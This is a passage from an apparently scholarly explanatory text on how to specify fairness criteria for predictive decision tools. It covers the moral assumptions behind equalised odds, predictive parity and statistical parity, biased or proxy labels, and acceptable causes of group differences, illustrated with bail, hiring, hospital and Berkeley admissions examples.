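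| Muslim students who wrote B papers | 100 | 2 |

In both religious groups, two-thirds of the students given each grade wrote papers that deserved it, so the teacher satisfied predictive parity. Yet a Buddhist student who wrote an A paper had a 2% chance of receiving an A, compared with more than 99% for a Muslim student who wrote one. Among students who wrote B papers, 0.5% of the Buddhists and 98% of the Muslims received an A.

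If the benefit is the grade and the justifier is the quality of the paper, students who wrote equally good papers must have the same chance of an A. This requirement is equalised odds, and the teacher violates it about as badly as possible. Deriving predictive parity from the same principle requires swapping the variables, so that having written a good paper becomes the benefit and the grade becomes the justifier. Once stated, these assumptions look absurd for a classroom, because students want the A and receiving one does not make them deserve it.

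### What the decision changes

The derivation of equalised odds above treats the decision as the benefit, worth the same to everyone. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) instead gives a separate value to each combination of decision and outcome. Let D = 1 stand for the decision, such as hiring or detaining someone, and D = 0 for the alternative. Y = 1 means the person has the predicted trait. The benefit to a person with outcome y who receives decision d is u(d, y), so the four values of u describe what the decision does to people.

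Suppose the true outcome is the justifier, so J = Y. Among people in group g with outcome y, a share P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = g) receives u(1, y) and the rest receive u(0, y). Their average benefit is therefore:

E(U | Y = y, G = g) = u(0, y) + [u(1, y) − u(0, y)] × P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = g)

If the four values are the same in every group, only the probability at the end can differ between groups. Equal expected benefit then requires equal probabilities, unless the bracket is zero, in which case people with outcome y receive u(0, y) on average in every group, whatever the rates are. So the author needs to require equal rates for people with outcome y only if the decision changes what happens to them. These rates are true positive rates for Y = 1 and false positive rates for Y = 0. If the decision matters to both kinds of people, the result is equalised odds.

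Baumann and colleagues prove that the gap in average benefit equals the gap in rates multiplied by the size of the bracket, so the bracket also shows how serious a remaining gap in rates is.

#### Hiring

Let Y = 1 mean that an applicant is qualified. Rejected applicants get a benefit of 0 and qualified hires get 1. Suppose an unqualified hire keeps the job for a year on full pay, which is worth 0.5. Hiring then benefits both qualified and unqualified applicants, so the employer must satisfy equalised odds. A 10-point gap between men and women in true positive rates is a difference of 0.1 in average benefit among qualified applicants, and the same gap in false positive rates is a difference of 0.05 among unqualified applicants.

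If the employer dismisses unqualified hires within days and they end up where they started, then u(1, 0) = u(0, 0) = 0 for them. The bracket is therefore zero and only the true positive rates have to match, which is the criterion Hardt and colleagues call equal opportunity. Baumann and Heitz (2022), in *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making*, note that a condition on false positive rates is unnecessary when unqualified people are indifferent between the two decisions. Deng and Varzi's remark that an employer can dismiss a bad hire is thus a reason to choose equal opportunity.

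If the unqualified hire gave up another job to take this one, u(1, 0) is negative. The bracket is then no longer zero, so fairness again requires equal false positive rates, this time to distribute a harm equally. Lending works the same way, since a loan can hurt a borrower who then defaults.

An author can also drop the condition on false positive rates for a moral reason. Baumann and Heitz extend the principle so that it applies only to the values of J that matter for fairness. An employer might accept that unqualified hires gain a year's pay but hold that they had no claim to it, so distributing such gains unevenly wrongs nobody. This gives the same constraint as assuming that unqualified hires gain nothing. But a critic could refute that factual assumption with payroll records, while disputing the value assumption requires an argument about who has a claim to the job. The specification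 should therefore state which assumption the author relies on.

#### Pretrial detention

Detention harms a defendant whether or not they would have reoffended. If detention counts as −1 and release as 0, the bracket is −1 for both kinds of defendant, and the derivation yields equalised odds. Defendants who would reoffend must then have the same chance of release in every group.

Baumann and Heitz would drop this second requirement. They argue that the main issue is how the harm of detention falls on people who are no danger to the public, and that differences in wrongful release are morally irrelevant. No fact about detention supports dropping the requirement, so anyone who drops it has to defend that choice as a value assumption. Some readers will reject the assumption, since part of ProPublica's complaint was that COMPAS underrated the risk of white reoffenders more often than that of Black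 reoffenders.

To test their constraint, Baumann and Heitz trained a model on the Broward County data and compared two rules for detention. A single cut-off at a predicted risk of 50% gave a false positive rate of 35% for Black defendants and 21% for white defendants. Equalising the rates at 30% required cut-offs of 51% for Black defendants and 44% for white defendants. This reduced accuracy only slightly, from 66.8% to 66.2%, but it raised white defendants' false positive rate by 9 points while lowering Black defendants' by 5.

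The separate cut-offs also conflict with the assumption that a mistake matters equally whoever suffers it. Babic and Johnson King calculate that a court using these cut-offs treats a wrongful detention as 1.04 times as bad as a wrongful release when the defendant is Black, but only 0.79 times as bad when the defendant is white. With this model, an author cannot give innocent defendants equal prospects and also give every mistake equal weight.

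### If everyone has an equal claim

Sometimes no J justifies giving one person more than another. The comparison is then between the average benefits of whole groups. If the decision is worth the same to everyone, this yields statistical parity.

Suppose instead that wrongful flagging is the only harm, so u(1, 0) = −1 and the other three values are zero. The average benefit in a group is then minus the share of its members whom the tool wrongly flags:

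E(U | G = g) = −P(D = 1 and Y = 0 | G = g)

Fairness now requires an equal false positive share. In the earlier bail example, where the base rate was 50% for the minority and 20% for the majority, equal false positive rates left 10% of the minority and 16% of the majority wrongly flagged. An author whose justifier is innocence finds nothing wrong with that, while one who gives every defendant an equal claim finds the majority worse off. To equalise the shares, an engineer would have to lower the majority's false positive rate to 12.5% or raise the minority's to 32%.

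The two authors disagree about whether people who would reoffend belong in the comparison. In bail decisions there is good reason to leave them out, because flagging them is never a mistake and including them makes the innocent members of a group with many reoffenders look better protected than they are. The false positive share suits an author who cares about the total burden of mistakes on a community, including the families of those detained.

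The following table lists the assumptions behind each criterion, provided that the values of u do not differ between groups.

| Who has an equal claim | What benefits or harms them | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | The decision, equally for all | Statistical parity |
| Everyone | Only a wrongful flag | Equal false positive share |
| People who match on chosen legitimate features | The decision, equally for all | Statistical parity among people who match on those features |
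| People with the same true outcome | The decision, whichever outcome they have | Equalised odds |
| People with the trait; the others do not matter for fairness or are unaffected | The decision | Equal true positive rates |
| People without the trait; the others do not matter for fairness or are unaffected | The decision | Equal false positive rates |
| People who received the same positive decision | Their later outcome | Predictive parity |

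### When the decision is the justifier

In the last row of the table, people have an equal claim because they received the same decision, and their later outcome helps or hurts them. As an example, Loi and colleagues imagine a company that lets amateurs drive in a Formula 1 race. After each client has driven alone for ten hours, the company advises them either to race or to stay away. The benefit is surviving the race. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view of warnings, Loi and colleagues suppose that clients who were advised to race have a claim to survive, while those who were warned do not. Clients who received the same advice must then be equally likely to survive, whatever their group. Loi and colleagues admit that they chose this theory of justice to fit the criterion, and that it ignores the pleasure of racing.

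In insurance, Loi and Baumann argue that customers who pay the same premium should have equal expected claims. The premium is the decision, the insurer's later payout is the benefit, and a higher premium justifies a larger payout.

In both cases people act on a recommendation or pay a price, and how well they do depends on what happens afterwards. In bail decisions, however, a defendant benefits from being free, whether or not they later reoffend, and a high-risk rating does not entitle them to anything. Northpointe therefore cannot use fair equality of chances to argue for predictive parity as a condition on detention. But Loi and colleagues apply their principle only to decisions, so the company could still defend predictive parity as a condition on what a court should believe, which is how Hellman defends equal accuracy.

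### Effort and circumstance

*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Loi and colleagues, 2018) had already derived several criteria from economists' models of equality of opportunity. These models divide a person's features into circumstances, such as race or family background, and "effort", which is everything the person is accountable for and may include talent. Opportunity is equal if people's prospects depend on their effort and not on their circumstances, so effort is one kind of justifier.

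The models differ in how they compare effort. Suppose education counts as effort and gender as circumstance. Of two women, Alice has five years of education and Anna has three. Of two men, Ben has seven and Bob has five. Under the version named after John Rawls, Alice and Bob must have the same job prospects because they have the same education. The economist John Roemer objects that circumstances also influence effort, so he compares people by their rank within their own group. Alice and Ben each rank first, so under this luck-egalitarian version they must have the same prospects, and Bob may get a worse job than Alice. An author who names education as the justifier has to say whether it is measured in years or by rank.

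Heidari and colleagues derive equalised odds from the Rawlsian version by assuming that the true outcome measures effort. They warn that this is a strong assumption, since past injustice can affect outcomes. Statistical parity follows if everyone is treated as having made the same effort. Equal accuracy follows only if every error is worth the same to the person it affects, so that an employee overpaid because of a model's error counts as no better off than one underpaid because of it. This is a good reason to avoid equal accuracy as a fairness constraint on salaries.

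They derive predictive parity from the luck-egalitarian version by treating the prediction as the measure of effort. Drunk-driving laws give this choice some support, because they punish drivers for the risk they create, whether or not they crash. In another of their examples, a model uses students' study behaviour to predict whether they will pass an online course's hard oral exam. Those who fail must wait a year to try again. Students are responsible for how they studied, and the exam result is what helps or hurts them, so a "pass" prediction should be equally reliable for every group.

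However, the proof gives everyone with the same prediction the same rank, which departs from Roemer's definition when groups receive positive predictions at different rates. Among the graded papers, the middle-ranked student in the Muslim group has an A and the middle-ranked student in the Buddhist group has a B, so people of equal rank have different grades. The exam example is persuasive without the ranking, because the students rely on the prediction when deciding whether to sit the exam.

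Heidari and colleagues also reinterpret the impossibility theorems. Equalised odds makes people accountable for their true outcomes, and predictive parity makes them accountable for their predictions. Usually at most one of these is acceptable in a given context, so there is often no moral reason to want both criteria. This helps an author who is confident about the justifier, but not stakeholders who disagree about it.

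### Patterns other than equality

Every criterion so far requires equality between groups, and one way to achieve equality is to make the better-off group worse off. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. The rise in white defendants' false positive rate in Baumann and Heitz's test is a partial example. Baumann and colleagues therefore make the pattern of justice a separate choice, alongside the benefit, the groups and the justifier, and discuss three alternatives to equality:

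- Maximin chooses the rule under which the worst-off group does best.
- Prioritarianism maximises the sum of the groups' benefits, with extra weight on the worst-off group.
- Sufficientarianism requires every group to reach a minimum and permits inequality above it.

Suppose one decision rule gives two groups average benefits of 9 and 4, a second gives them 6 and 5, and a third gives them 3 and 3. Equality selects the third rule, although both groups do worse under it than under either of the others. Maximin selects the second. A prioritarian selects the first if the worse-off group's benefit has twice the weight of the other group's, and the second if it has more than three times the weight. A sufficientarian who sets the minimum at 4 accepts the first and the second.

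Baumann and colleagues use a hypothetical cancer drug to show how much the pattern and the benefit values can matter. Over the next year, a patient who takes the drug loses nothing if there are no side effects and the equivalent of 0.8 years of healthy life if there are. An untreated patient loses 0.4. If p is the probability of avoiding side effects, treatment has an expected loss of 0.8(1 − p), which is below 0.4 only when p is above 0.5. The hospital treats exactly the patients who meet this condition. Fewer minority patients qualify, because the clinical trials underrepresented them and they are more likely to have side effects.

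This is unfair by the standard of statistical parity. To satisfy that standard, the hospital could treat more minority patients, but treating one with p = 0.3 raises the expected loss from 0.4 to 0.56. It could also refuse to treat majority patients who would benefit. Under a maximin rule that uses the actual benefit values, the hospital would do neither. The example assumes that p is accurate for both groups. An author should question that assumption before accepting the hospital's rule, because better trials might help the minority more than any change of cut-off.

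In an experiment on data from 1,994 American communities, Heidari and colleagues compared two ways of training a model to predict violent crime. One maximised the average benefit of the worst-off group. The other closed the gaps between white-majority and other communities in how far the model over- or underpredicted crime. The second method closed these gaps quickly but left the disadvantaged group with a much lower average benefit. The researchers made up the benefit functions for illustration, so the result shows that a constraint can backfire but is not evidence that one has done so in policing.

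Even with realistic benefit values, requiring equality between groups can deny help to the people who need it most. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) proves that the best trade-offs between a decision-maker's goals and a single measure of fairness always come from applying a cut-off to each group's probabilities, but the cut-off may be a maximum instead of a minimum. In a simulated example, a treatment gives ill patients a benefit of 1 and healthy ones a harm of 1. For most levels of fairness, the best rule in one group treated only the patients who were less likely to be ill. Refusing those who needed treatment most brought that group's average benefit down to the other's with little loss to the decision-maker's goals.

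This can happen with whole-group averages when a decision helps some people and harms others. An author can prevent it by requiring that, within each group, patients more likely to benefit come first. Maximin removes the incentive to lower the better-off group's benefit, but it does not by itself guarantee a sensible order within each group. Wilms and Heitz's theorem does not cover equalised odds, which involves two measures at once.

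### Claims and individual chances

Fair equality of chances concerns only group averages, so it is a weaker requirement than the word "chances" may suggest. In the philosopher John Broome's more demanding theory, fairness requires that "claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength". A claim is a reason to give someone a good that we owe them, for example because they need it. When two patients have equal claims to one kidney, only one can receive it, but a lottery provides what Broome calls surrogate fairness by giving them equal chances.

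Sune Holm applied this theory to prediction. If all innocent defendants have an equal claim to release, equal false positive rates seem to give them equal chances of release. Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, object that a group's false positive rate is not any individual member's chance of being wrongly flagged. Most tools always give the same output for the same inputs, so once a defendant's data are fixed, their chance of being wrongly flagged is in effect zero or one.

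Averages can also hide differences between smaller groups. Suppose a tool has a false positive rate of 30% for Black women and white men, and 10% for Black men and white women. If the four groups have equally many innocent members, the rate is 20% for women, men, Black people and white people, yet the rate for Black women is three times the rate for Black men. An author who cares about this difference has to name the combined groups in the specification.

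Castro, in *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?*, adds that claims often differ in strength. If a city hands out therapy vouchers and people who would commit more crimes need them more, a rule about equal claims does not determine how much better the neediest should do. He proposes asking instead whether the prediction about a person would have been different if they had belonged to another race. Answering that question requires assumptions about causes.

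Loi and colleagues accept that Broome's standard is far stronger than any error-rate criterion, and do not claim to meet it. A specification that relies on their principle should therefore guarantee only that innocent defendants of each race are wrongly detained at the same average rate, not that each defendant has an equal chance.

### Where the scheme breaks

People disagree about what counts as a justifier, and the formalism cannot settle this. Rawls allows talent to justify unequal positions, while others regard it as luck. A lender can treat the ability to repay as the justifier, and a critic can reply that discrimination made some applicants unable to repay. Roemer proposes that societies decide such questions democratically, and Heidari and colleagues leave them to stakeholders and domain experts. Researchers have also tried to infer J and U from people's answers to questions about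 particular decisions.

An agreed justifier may be impossible to measure. In one of Loi and colleagues' examples, a city gives cash to families to keep children in school. The benefit is the cash, and the justifier, J, is that the child would otherwise leave early. Loi and colleagues derive equalised odds by using the recorded outcome as J. But if the cash works, the records misclassify the children it helped as children who would have stayed anyway. Suppose 100 children in each of two groups would leave without help, and the city gives cash to the families of 50 of them in each group. In the first group, the cash keeps 40 of the 50 in school, so the records show 60 leavers, of whom 10 received cash. In the second, it keeps 20 of the 50 in school, so the records show 80 leavers, of whom 30 received cash. The recorded true positive rates are 17% and 38%, although the city reached half of the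 children in need in both groups. Loi and colleagues acknowledge that decisions can change the outcomes being predicted, but leave the problem outside their theory.

The values in the benefit table may also differ between groups. If wrongful detention does an average of 1.5 units of harm to minority defendants and 1 unit to majority defendants, equal expected harm to the innocent requires false positive rates in a ratio of two to three, such as 20% for minority defendants and 30% for majority defendants. Baumann and colleagues allow separate values for each group, citing Amartya Sen's point that people differ in what they can do with the same resources. They concede that the benefits are hard to define in practice and offer no general method for defining them.

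Setting a separate harm value for each group does not help when harm varies within a group and the tool's errors are related to that variation. Suppose detention causes 2 units of harm to a defendant with a job and 1 unit to a defendant without one, and half of the innocent defendants in each group have jobs. The average harm of detaining an innocent defendant is then 1.5 units in both groups, and suppose the false positive rate is 20% in both. If everyone wrongly flagged in one group has a job and no one wrongly flagged in the other does, the average harm per innocent defendant is 0.4 units in the first group and 0.2 in the second. Detecting this difference requires adding up the harm to each person instead of multiplying the false positive rate by the average harm, which requires an estimate of how much detention would harm each defendant.

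## Stating how far the recorded outcomes can be trusted

The derivation of equalised odds from fair equality of chances used the true outcome as the justifier. In a bail specification, that justifier is innocence, but the data contain only arrests. Some people reoffend without getting caught, and the police sometimes arrest people who have done nothing. An author who requires equal false positive rates therefore also assumes something about how arrests relate to crimes, and has to state that assumption in the specification.

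### True traits and recorded traits

The usual vocabulary for such assumptions comes from *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016), whose running example is college admissions. A college decides which traits to judge applicants by, such as intelligence or grit. These true traits form the "construct space". Nobody can observe grit directly, so the college relies on a substitute such as a questionnaire score. The recorded traits form the "observed space". An observation process turns true traits into recorded ones, and a decision rule maps the recorded traits to decisions.

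The three researchers later divided decisions in the same way. Ideally the college would admit people according to their potential, but its data contain only past students' grades. A model that predicts recorded grades from recorded traits therefore depends on two observation processes, one for the inputs and one for the outcomes.

Each space has a measure of how far apart two people are for the task at hand, and observation can distort these distances. Structural bias is a systematic difference between groups in how true traits are recorded. Friedler and colleagues measure it by dividing the distortion between groups by the average distortion within them, so noise that affects everyone alike does not count. They cite research which found that verbal questions on the SAT, an American admissions test, functioned differently for African American test-takers, so the same score may not indicate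 the same ability.

### Two assumptions about the data

Nobody can inspect the construct space, so a designer has to assume something about it. One option is to assume "what you see is what you get", meaning the records preserve the distances between people, apart from a small error. A college that assumes this believes it can correctly compare applicants' abilities using some combination of grades and test scores. The other option is to assume "we're all equal", meaning the true traits have nearly the same distribution in every group. Under this assumption, any gap between groups in the records is a sign of structural bias.

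The two assumptions can both be true or both be false, because one concerns the link between traits and records and the other concerns only the traits. Both are true if the records are accurate and show no gap between the groups, and both are false if the groups really differ and the records exaggerate the difference.

Friedler and colleagues also allow a second reading of "we're all equal". On this reading the groups do differ, but the decision-maker should treat them as if they did not, because the difference comes from something outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school. They use one axiom for both readings because the mathematics is the same.

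Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) object in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* that this merges two claims. They distinguish a person's innate potential, the abilities they have developed by the time of the decision, and the measurements of those abilities. The first claim is that the groups have equal abilities and measurement creates the gap. The second is that the groups have equal potential, but unequal lives have created a real gap in ability.

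Suppose a bank's records show that women repay loans less reliably than men. If lenders were more lenient with men who paid late, the records misstate how reliable women are. But the records may be accurate, for example because women are more often single parents and so find repayment harder. Better data could expose the lenient treatment, but it would only confirm a real difference. An author who treats the difference as real must also make a value assumption about whether it may count in lending decisions, and should state that assumption separately from any factual claim about the records.

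### Why no single rule serves both

Friedler and colleagues prove a guarantee for each assumption. If the records are accurate, treating people with similar records similarly also treats truly similar people similarly. If the groups are alike, giving them similar decisions overall does not discriminate between them, however biased the records are.

Neither guarantee covers records that exaggerate a real difference. Suppose 50% of one group and 40% of another would repay a loan, but biased records show 50% and 30%. A lender that follows the records approves 50% and 30%, which doubles the real gap. A lender that approves 45% of each group has to reject some people in the first group who would repay and accept some in the second who would not.

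Equalised odds compares predictions with recorded outcomes, so it belongs with the first assumption. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, prove this using a criterion they call disparity amplification. A model amplifies disparity if two groups' rates of positive predictions differ by more than their true base rates do.

Statistical parity leaves no gap in predictions between groups, so it can never amplify disparity. But it limits accuracy if the true base rates differ. If they are 50% and 20%, for example, no model that satisfies statistical parity can average more than 85% accuracy across the two groups.

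For equalised odds, write p for a group's recorded base rate. The share of the group that receives a positive prediction is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If both rates are the same in the two groups, subtracting one share from the other gives:

gap in positive predictions = (TPR − FPR) × gap in recorded base rates

The bracket cannot exceed 1 in size, so the gap in predictions cannot exceed the gap in the records. This rules out amplification only if the records are accurate. In the earlier hiring example, the two groups had recorded base rates of 50% and 20%, and an employer with a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 20% hired 45% of the first group and 30% of the second. This 15-point gap is half the recorded one, but if the two groups are in fact equally fit for the job, their fitness does not justify any gap.

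Predictive parity does not offer even this conditional protection. Yeom and Tschantz construct a model that satisfies predictive parity but does little more than output a person's group.

They regard both assumptions as unrealistic and propose a scale between them. Let α be the fraction of the recorded gap in base rates that is real, so that α is 0 under "We're all equal" and 1 if the records are accurate. The gap in positive predictions may be at most α times the recorded gap. By the equation above, a tool that satisfies equalised odds passes if α is at least TPR − FPR, so the employer's tool passes only if at least half of the recorded gap is real.

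COMPAS fails this test for every value of α. At ProPublica's cut-off, it rated 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants as higher risk, a gap of 24 points, compared with a gap of 12 points in recorded rearrests. We can therefore conclude that the tool amplified disparity without distrusting the arrest data. But amplification does not prove unfairness, because the label reader in Hedden's coin rooms also amplifies disparity. Yeom and Tschantz treat a failed test as a reason to investigate.

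### A fair model that fails the test

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each contain 200 who have the predicted trait. A model has a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups. In the second group, the records wrongly list 80 people as having the trait, and these errors are unrelated to the model's flags. The model therefore flags 10% of the 80, and those 8 flags appear correct in the records.

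| | First group | Second group, in truth | Second group, as recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the trait | 200 | 200 | 280 |
| Of these, flagged | 140 | 140 | 148 |
| True positive rate | 70% | 70% | 53% |
| People without the trait | 800 | 800 | 720 |
| Of these, flagged | 80 | 80 | 72 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The model treats the groups identically but fails equalised odds by 17 points. A perfect model would also fail, because it would flag the 200 people in the second group who have the trait, while the records list 280. A model that reproduced the records, including their mistakes, would pass.

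An engineer who has only the recorded columns cannot tell what went wrong, because the same figures would appear if the records were accurate and the model missed almost half the people with the trait in the second group. Deng and Varzi illustrate this kind of problem with a riddle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green when observed before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald seen before that date fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", so the observations alone do not determine which color to expect afterward.

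Enforcing equality on the recorded labels would make this fair model unfair. One method is to lower the second group's cut-off until the recorded true positive rate reaches 70%, or 196 of 280. Suppose the model then flags 88% of the people who have the trait and 25% of those who do not. The 196 would consist of 176 of the 200 real cases and 20 of the 80 false ones. The number of people wrongly flagged in the second group would rise from 80 to 200. If the flag leads to detention and the false records are mistaken arrests, the change increases mistaken detentions in the group that had the mistaken arrests.

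That adjustment equalises only the true positive rates, since the false positive rates are now 10% and 25%. To equalise both rates, as equalised odds requires, the engineer could instead worsen the predictions for the first group until its true positive rate falls to 53%, keeping its false positive rate at 10%. The model would then miss 94 people with the trait in that group instead of 60, with no benefit to the second group. Standard software routinely makes such adjustments. Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit, has a function that fits a separate cut-off for each group to the recorded labels. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested it in eight evaluations, from criminal justice to education.

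Bad records can also hide unfairness, as the mistaken rearrests did in the earlier bail example. This happens here if heavy policing of a neighbourhood raises both its residents' risk scores and their chance of a mistaken arrest. If the model therefore flags 56 of the 80 falsely recorded people instead of 8, the recorded rates match the first group's exactly, even though the model has wrongly flagged 16% of the people without the trait. An author who assumes that the labels contain errors must therefore also say whether the model is likely to make the same errors.

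### Accurate records of the wrong thing

Mistaken arrests are label errors, because the record is wrong about what it is meant to describe. In a proxy error, the record is accurate but describes something other than the trait that matters. For example, a university might want students who succeed but record whether they graduate within six years. Yeom and Tschantz point out that some groups may contain many people who take longer and still succeed.

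Deng and Varzi connect such errors with the philosophy of measurement. Measuring means assigning numbers to things so that relations between the numbers match relations between the things. Assuming such a match is harmless for the lengths of two rods, because we can lay them side by side and see which extends further. But an employer measuring job performance may have only old performance reviews, which also reflect the culture of past managers and teams. The type of scale also matters, because a rating from 1 to 5 may establish only an order, and averaging such ratings assumes that every step is the same size.

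Their discussion of induction is less convincing. They imagine a model that learns from twenty years of biased hiring that "women perform worse", because learning algorithms favour the simplest explanation of the data. But the simplest description of these data is that the firm hired few women, which is true. The mistake is treating "hired" as "good at the job", and a more complicated model trained on the same label would inherit it. An author can prevent this by stating what the label records and what it is supposed to represent. Their example of predictive policing raises a separate problem. If the police patrol more where past arrests were frequent, they make more arrests there, and the new records seem to confirm the prediction. The specification should therefore also state whether decisions based on the tool will affect its future data.

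The best-known proxy error involves a commercial tool that American hospitals used to select patients for extra help with complex health needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that the tool used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a proxy for health. Because of unequal access to care, less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, yet cost still looked like an effective proxy by some measures of accuracy.

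The study used the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

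A constraint defined on cost could not have revealed this, since the bills could all be correct. The researchers found it by comparing the scores with diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs. These measures are imperfect too, because patients who see doctors less often have fewer chances to be diagnosed. Black patients had fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.3 a year against 4.9), so the count of illnesses may understate the gap.

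According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of cost and chronic illness. Changing the target in this way reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow up care in hospitals is racially biased* reports an 84% reduction.

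### Apparent parity in hiring

Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Fairness*, tested what happens when the outcomes are biased human decisions. They used data from an earlier audit study in which researchers sent 40,208 fictitious résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 American cities. The résumés described applicants of different ages with comparable skills and experience. Employers called back 19% of the younger applicants and 14% of the middle-aged and older ones.

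Before training models to predict callbacks, Sariola and colleagues applied a common remedy, deleting older applicants without a callback from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate. With one type of model, a random forest, the false positive rate on the recorded callbacks was 3.1 points lower for younger applicants than for older ones, which suggested a slight bias against younger applicants.

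They also measured the difference on repaired labels. For each applicant, they estimated how much being young raised the chance of a callback. They then removed callbacks from the young applicants who seemed to have benefited most from their age, and gave callbacks to older applicants, until the groups' callback rates were equal. On these labels, the same models had a difference of +4.2 points, a bias against older applicants, and a neural network had a difference of +9.5 points.

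Repairing the training data as well reduced the random forest's difference to 1.7 points and slightly lowered its accuracy. Part of that improvement is expected, because the same procedure produced the training and test labels. The repair also relabels particular people based on an estimate, and Sariola and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the applicants' true quality. The evidence that the original callbacks were biased is much stronger, because it comes from the experiment, not the repair.

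Researchers can also corrupt accurate labels on purpose to see how the measurements change. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) did this for models that outline objects in pictures. In one data set, increasing the corruption from 50% to 75% reduced the measured gap between groups from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the true gap grew from 5.5% to 17.0%. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that wrong labels in the training data harmed fairness considerably more than having too few examples of the disadvantaged group. When 20% of that group's labels were flipped, it was better to leave the group out of the training data altogether.

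### What evidence can test

Investigators can test a claim about the records if they can obtain a better measurement for at least a sample. In the example of the two groups, the model is fair if 80 of the second group's 280 positive records, or about 29%, are false. Suppose investigators establish the truth about a random sample of these files. If about 29% are false, errors in the records explain the whole gap. If only 5% are false, the model's real true positive rate in that group is about 55%, and most of the gap comes from the model. Investigators can also check whether false records are more common among flagged files than unflagged ones, which would suggest that the model reproduces the errors in the records.

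An audit study tests only whether decision-makers treat comparable people differently. The researchers wrote equivalent résumés for each age group, so "we're all equal" was true of the fictitious applicants. It remains an assumption about real applicants, whose experience or training may differ between age groups. The audit alone therefore does not justify equal hiring rates, but it is a good reason to distrust past callbacks as a measure of who deserved one.

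Nobody can record whether a detained defendant would have reoffended if released, or how a rejected applicant would have performed. Traits such as grit or a propensity to commit crime can only be inferred from other measurements, each of which needs its own assumption. Yeom and Tschantz cite evidence that the police arrest Black Americans more often than white Americans who commit the same offence. This is a reason not to treat arrests as an accurate record of offending, but it does not show how much of the recorded gap in reoffending is real, because the data omit crimes that the police never discover.

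Yeom and Tschantz would settle the value of α through social research and public dialogue. Until then, an author can state the lowest value at which the chosen constraint still avoids amplifying disparity. For the employer above, that value is 0.5, so anyone who believes that less than half of the recorded gap is real has a specific reason to reject the constraint.

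## Stating which causes of a group difference are acceptable

Even when the records are accurate and the groups really differ, whoever writes a specification has to state whether the difference may count in the decision, which often depends on its cause. An employer might accept hiring fewer women because fewer female applicants hold a required licence, but not because interviewers mark women down. The writer can express this as a value assumption about which causal paths from group membership to the decision are acceptable.

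### Admissions at Berkeley

For the autumn of 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied for graduate study. The statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues analysed the data in 1975. These are the figures for the six largest departments:

| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
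| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 44.5% | 1,835 | 30.4% |

Men's overall admission rate was 14 percentage points higher than women's, but women had the higher rate in four of the six departments. About half of the men and 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted nearly two-thirds of their applicants. If men and women had applied to each department in the same proportions, and each department's admission rates for men and women had stayed the same, 39% of men and 43% of women would have got in.

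Someone who considers choice of department an acceptable cause of the difference will conclude that the admissions committees did not disfavour women overall. A critic might answer that the 14-point gap still needs a remedy, because schools and families had steered women away from the departments with the most room, or because the university should have funded more places where women applied. Even if they agree on every number in the table, the first person would write a constraint requiring equal admission rates within each department, while the critic would require statistical parity across the university.

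### Listing the attributes that may count

The simplest way to record such a judgement is to list the acceptable attributes. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a fairness requirement name the people it protects, the protected characteristics, the fairness criterion, and any attributes whose use is justified in that context even if it leads to discrimination. Its example of a justified attribute is eyesight in applications for a driving test. Someone defending Berkeley's admissions would list the department each applicant chose.

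The justification covers only one decision, even if the data is reused in others. Ramadan and colleagues describe a bank that uses customers' nationality and place of birth to assess the risk of money laundering, as regulations require. If the bank then feeds the resulting risk score into a model that sets credit limits, nationality also influences lending, although nobody has justified using it for that purpose.

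With a list of acceptable causes, an auditor can test whether anything else connects group membership to the decision. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) presents a test of whether a ranking still depends on group membership after accounting for the legitimate features. The auditor needs the features, the groups and the ranking, but not the formula that produced it.

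The two sides in the Berkeley case disagree about why an attribute differs between groups. A list of attributes does not record the reason, so an author needs a causal model to state it.

### Marking variables in a causal diagram

A causal diagram has an arrow from one variable to another if the first may directly influence the second. A missing arrow is a stronger assumption than an arrow, because it rules out a direct influence. A minimal diagram of Berkeley admissions has arrows from gender to department, from department to admission, and from gender to admission.

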